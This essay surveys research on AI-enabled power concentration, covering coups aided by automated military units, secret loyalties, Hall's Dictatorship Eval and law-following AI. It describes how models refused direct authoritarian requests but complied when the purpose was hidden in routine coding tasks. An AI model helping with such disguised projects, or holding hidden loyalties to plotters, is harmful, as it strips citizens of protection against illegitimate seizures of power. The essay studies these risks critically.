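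Automating an army can make a coup easier or harder, depending on whether the automated units obey the plotters or the constitution. Suppose an army has 100 units and a coup succeeds once 50 support it. If people command all the units, the plotters must persuade half of them. If 20 units are automated and obey the plotters, they need only 30 of the other 80, or 37.5%. With 50 such units, they need nobody else. But if the 20 automated units obey the constitution and oppose the coup, the plotters need 50 of the other 80, or 62.5%.

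Some past coups needed very few people. In *Extreme power concentration*, an article published later in 2025, Hadshar cites figures collected by coup researcher Erica De Bruin: 60 troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten in Ghana in 1981. Another of her examples, the 150 soldiers who overthrew Gabon's president, is less convincing because French troops restored him within days. Hadshar also notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies.

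These cases suggest that taking power already requires few accomplices, as long as everyone else gives in. Keeping it takes many more, because someone has to collect taxes, police the streets and run the hospitals. AI might therefore change what happens after a coup more than the coup itself, because a junta that could govern without the civil service would not need to bargain with it.

Some safety researchers suggest giving AI systems different allegiances so that they check one another, much as James Madison wanted ambition to counteract ambition. Rulers have long done something similar by setting up rival armed forces. De Bruin found that this makes coups less likely to succeed, but that creating a new rival force can provoke the existing army to attempt a coup. Governments might face the same danger if they introduced a second set of military AI systems after the first was in place.

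### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar originally wrote her article about coups. She told Qureshi in a December 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours that she broadened it partly because coups are a "more spicy framing" likely to start political fights, and partly because she had come to care more about other routes to power.

The article describes three routes to concentrated power: seizing power with AI, becoming rich enough to bypass existing institutions, and making it harder for other people to understand what is happening. Hadshar worries most about combinations of the three. In her invented example, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The American government merges the industry into a secret project, and Apex gets three of the nine seats on the council that runs it and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When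 the president tries to block an Apex merger, the council's models predict economic collapse and a Chinese victory, and the attempt fails. Apex's executives eventually become powerful enough to take over openly, but they don't need to.

Elections could continue even as power becomes concentrated. Hadshar imagines parties using biased AI to choose candidates, who then compete to offer voters the best state benefits. People would be getting richer and might not notice that a few company owners were deciding foreign policy and investment.

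Qureshi objected that retired and unemployed people can vote even though they produce little, so perhaps people value political equality for its own sake. Hadshar agreed that values matter but doubted they would be enough. She said that most of the world does not live in democracies and that AI could change people's beliefs quickly. She wanted a safeguard that did not depend on the goodwill of whoever ended up in charge. A democratic theorist could accept all this and still object that it concerns what sustains democracy. It does not explain why people who produce nothing are entitled to a vote, which is the argument those people would need.

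Hadshar also suggests that Norway may have stayed democratic because it depends too little on oil to suffer the usual political effects. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30% of Norway's government revenue, compared with 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If nearly all government revenue came from AI, even old democracies could be in danger.

Political scientists still disagree about whether dependence on oil makes countries more authoritarian. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that it did not. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that it did from the 1970s, when governments took control of the industry from foreign companies. If they are right, it matters whether a government owns the AI or only taxes it. A government that relied on taxes from powerful private companies might have to listen to them instead of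 its citizens.

Many remedies move power from one group to another. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that government oversight of AI companies could prevent a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. Even audits for secret loyalties could remove a company's means of stopping an abusive government. She compared the problem to framing the American constitution, where each new check needs its own check. If she had to pick one area to work on, she would choose AI tools that help people understand what is happening, such as fact-checking and forecasting tools, because they would help against several routes to concentrated power. She would also like legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have access to the best AI, so that the executive is not alone in having it.

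### Whether democracy depended on elites needing workers

Hadshar's economic argument assumes that ordinary people have power largely because others need their work. Safety researchers writing on LessWrong in 2026 looked for support for this idea in classic studies of democracy, and argued from them that AI would weaken democracy by making workers dispensable. They cited Barrington Moore, Seymour Martin Lipset and Robert Dahl on the importance of wealth, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson on democracy as a bargain between capital and labour. Some of these scholars' claims support the argument better than others.

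Moore fits this argument worst, because in his account an elite's need for labour could be a reason to repress workers. In *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966), he concluded "No bourgeois, no democracy", meaning that parliamentary government needed an independent class of town dwellers. He thought landlords who relied on large numbers of cheap peasants were among democracy's main enemies. In Prussia, they used the state to keep peasants obedient. Many English landlords instead enclosed their land for commercial farming and drove the peasants off it, which Moore considered brutal but helpful to democracy in the long run.

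Lipset argued in 1959 that stable democracies tended to be richer, more industrial, more urban and better educated. He thought wealth softened political conflict, partly by enlarging the middle class. AI could make a country richer while leaving its middle class without work. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi later argued that wealth helps democracies survive but does not create them. Przeworski noted that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. That is reassuring for rich countries, unless wealth protected democracy only because it came with millions of workers whom governments needed.

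Dahl comes closer to the safety researchers' view. In *Polyarchy* (1971), he argued that a government is more likely to tolerate its opponents when suppressing them would do it more harm than tolerating them, which is more likely when money, knowledge and the means of violence are spread among many groups. Labour is only one such resource, so on Dahl's account, people who lost their jobs could keep some power if they had independent organisations, property or good AI of their own.

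In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can sometimes organise and threaten to overthrow it. The elite can respond by using force, offering money or extending the vote. Money may not be enough, because the elite can stop paying when the threat passes. Extending the vote is a more lasting promise, since it lets the majority set taxes even then.

Suppose revolution would be worth 30 a year to the poor after the damage it caused, and the elite could pay them at most 50 in any year. If the poor can threaten revolution only half the time, they will receive at most 25 a year on average, so they would rather revolt. The elite can prevent this by granting the vote, if democracy is worth more than 30 a year to the poor. But if the threat is present 80% of the time, payments could average as much as 40, and the elite could prevent a revolt without giving up power.

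The model depends on the poor being able to revolt and on repression being costly, not on the elite needing the poor as workers. Loyal military AI would make repression much cheaper, so the model supports the argument about soldiers better than the one about workers. Labour matters indirectly, because Acemoglu and Robinson think repression costs factory owners more than landowners, as unrest does more damage to industry. Strikes would be much less of a threat to the owner of a factory without workers.

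Acemoglu and Robinson's model also supports a suggestion Hadshar made to 80,000 Hours. If AI automates office work before manual work, manual workers might become more powerful for a time, and people could use this period to strengthen their institutions. In the model's terms, they should demand lasting rights while they can still make threats, rather than settle for generous benefits. But in the model, elites can also overthrow a democracy later, and AI could make that easier.

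Other scholars dispute parts of this picture. Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens argued that the working class was the most consistent supporter of democracy, because industry brought workers together and let them organise. Ben Ansell and David Samuels gave more credit to newly rich groups that wanted protection from the state. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman, whom Hadshar cites on democratic decline, found that conflict over inequality drove only about half of the transitions to democracy they studied between 1980 and 2008.

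Most of these scholars would therefore find it too strong to claim that democracy depended on elites needing mass labour. A more defensible claim is that democracy lasts when many groups can cause trouble for elites who ignore them. AI threatens that ability too, but this claim suggests more ways to respond. Unions, churches and parties would still have a role after their members had lost their jobs, which is close to what Farrell and Han recommend.

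The argument about coups also relies more on borrowed theory than the argument about workers does. Without Singh's theory, it would be hard to explain how a small automated force could defeat a much larger army. The theory therefore passes the second test, which is whether an argument depends on the concept it borrows. The argument about workers cites Moore and Lipset but would be the same without them.

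### Defining extreme concentration

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Stead and Hobbs tried to distinguish the most serious dangers from ordinary inequality and monopoly. Under their definition, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully challenge or reverse it. A very rich company would not meet this definition if courts or voters could still constrain it.

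The third part includes a mechanism they call human redundancy, which is essentially the argument of "Gradual Disempowerment" that automation makes citizens dispensable. Stead and Hobbs apply similar reasoning to the generals, senior officials and company boards that leaders have depended on and that could remove them. Loyal AI could let a leader govern without these people.

Stead and Hobbs adapt their definition of power from the sociologist Max Weber, who described it as the chance of carrying out one's will despite resistance. But Weber thought this concept was too broad to be much use in sociology. He focused more on domination, the likelihood that people will obey a command. He argued that rulers need a staff to carry out their orders and that they try to make people believe in their right to rule. This is closer to the problem Stead and Hobbs describe, since AI might give a ruler a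 staff that would obey without believing in that right.

Under the second part of Stead and Hobbs's definition, concentrated power causes harm only when it is exercised in a way that disempowers others. The political philosopher Philip Pettit would disagree. He argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. If a company controlled a country's army through secret loyalties but never used them, Pettit would say that the country's citizens had already lost their freedom. The definition could accommodate his view by including the unchecked ability to disempower people, whether or not anyone uses it.

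Stead and Hobbs thank Hadshar and three other people for comments on earlier drafts. None of the four is known mainly as a democratic theorist. The political theory in this definition thus seems to have come from books, as it did in the paper on gradual disempowerment.

### AI that obeys the law

Hadshar recommends training government AI to follow the law, so that it would refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power. Political philosophers have helped to develop this remedy. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to build law into AI systems. Its 17 authors include the political philosophers Seth Lazar and Iason Gabriel, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the safety researchers Stephen Casper and Lewis Hammond, and Cullen O'Keefe, who helped to develop the idea of law-following AI.

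Kolt and colleagues base their case on legitimacy. Companies write most of the rules that models now follow, whereas in a democracy the law should come from an open process that people can hold to account. Without this contrast, they would have much less reason to prefer a statute to a well-written company policy, so the paper passes the second test. They treat the law as a minimum standard and do not expect it to replace other forms of alignment or the regulation of AI companies.

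One option is to have an AI system follow the rules that would apply to a person in its place. For example, a military AI would refuse an order that a human soldier would have to refuse. California and New York already have laws that mention models committing acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, but the acts listed don't include helping to overthrow the government.

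An AI that obeys the law gives less protection against leaders who change the law. An elected government with a large majority can pack the courts, redraw electoral districts and restrict the press, all by passing laws. Lazar and Cuéllar named this as one of the main threats to democracy, and an AI that followed each new law would help to carry it out. A model could instead interpret laws according to the constitution's purpose, which is one of the methods Kolt and colleagues discuss, but it would then be acting as an unappointed constitutional court.

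Another question is whose law applies, since an AI system might run on servers in one country, belong to a company in another and affect people in a third. Kolt and colleagues list several ways to choose but leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide. The choice of law could be decisive in a coup, because both sides usually claim to be the lawful government.

### Hall's test and Anthropic's use of it

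Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, is the clearest case of a political scientist joining this research. In an excerpt in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI and Constitutions, from My Hoover Institution Colleague Andy Hall* (2026), he says he studies how societies restrain their most powerful members. He had earlier helped Meta design oversight of its decisions about what users may post. His Free Systems lab publishes quickly online because "we're trying to speak directly to the labs and to governments", he said in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*.

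In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, Hall proposed using AI to improve self-government. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that much would depend on who controlled such systems and how that control was supervised. Hall quoted the reply a week later when he introduced his best-known test, which examines how AI models respond to authoritarian requests.

Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models on 138 scenarios in March 2026. He based the scenarios on methods authoritarian governments have used, such as mass surveillance and persecuting critics, and wrote them at six levels of difficulty. Other AI models scored the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

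The results were much worse when Hall hid the purpose in computer code. He asked for routine changes, such as fixing a bug in a database that scored citizens' loyalty, and all five models nearly always complied. Human officials can make the same mistake when they see only a small part of a larger project. These models are several versions old, so their scores are of little use for judging today's systems, but the method still applies.

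Hall recognises that the test raises a political question. A request to measure "citizen engagement" could come from a city trying to improve its services or from a police state, and a model may not be able to tell which. Companies that train models to refuse such requests may overrule elected governments. Hall wants models to recognise what they are helping to build, and democratic institutions to decide what the models should do about it. He also thinks people should worry less about AI itself becoming a dictator, which is the safety field's oldest fear, and more about officials or company employees misusing it.

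Hall reported in Free Systems that Anthropic later used the test to train and evaluate Claude Opus 4.8. The company renamed the test "Undermining liberal democracy", and the new model scored better. This is strong evidence under the fourth test, which concerns changes in what a company does, because the practice can be traced to a named political scientist's work. The improvement is harder to interpret, since a model trained on particular scenarios may do well on those and fail on others. Hall wants new scenarios that companies cannot see in advance.

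He also warns that no such test can restrain the head of an AI company, who could change the model. In the same post, he therefore called for constitutions that limit the people who control AI, and began planning research on whether AI will concentrate power. The Hoover Institution's *Human Empowerment in the Age of AI* lists him on a team that will develop an agenda on the same question. The team meets the third test, which covers new posts and programmes.

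Hall also opened an invitation-only meeting at Hoover on 1 May 2026, "Designing Liberty in an Algorithmic Age". According to the Hoover Institution, speakers from leading technology organisations discussed who controls advanced AI and how democracies might constrain them. A later session covered tests for political risks, including AI that centralises power. Other sessions covered AI agents as political representatives, forecasting and the future of universities. Hoover's account names no speaker except Hall, who argued in his opening remarks that AI is changing faster than universities and policymakers can respond. The account therefore provides no evidence that a democratic theorist and a safety researcher responded to each other there.

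### Company rules and new money

AI companies began making promises about power before most of these exchanges started. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude goes further and relies on the same mechanism as "AI-Enabled Coups", which is that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people to cooperate. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, as a soldier or official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

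To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone gained it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can hold that person to account, and whether they act openly. The rule could not work without some such standard. These ideas are common in democratic theory, but almost everyone who lives in a democracy knows them, so their presence does not show that a theorist supplied them. The argument about cooperation may have come from the coup paper, which came out nine months earlier, but La Boétie's version had been available for more than four centuries.

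One objection, raised in a research agenda in Lawfare, is that the public has no established way to contest documents like this one. Anthropic, for example, wrote the standard its own model would use to judge whether the company was abusing its power.

The field was still small in 2025. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar counted a few dozen people working on the problem, not all of them full-time, and knew of one public grant programme, worth $4 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, has since invited proposals on the topic.

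Political theorists and other academics have also studied AI and power independently of the AI safety field. The Ash Center's *Political Economy of AI Essay Collection* came from a Harvard conference whose participants examined how the AI industry already favours powerful companies over ordinary people. They wanted AI to provide more public goods, and their argument did not depend on the possibility of a future coup. AI safety donors could also fund this kind of research, but they would have to accept that some applicants consider today's AI companies part of the problem, including companies that employ many of the donors' friends and former grantees.
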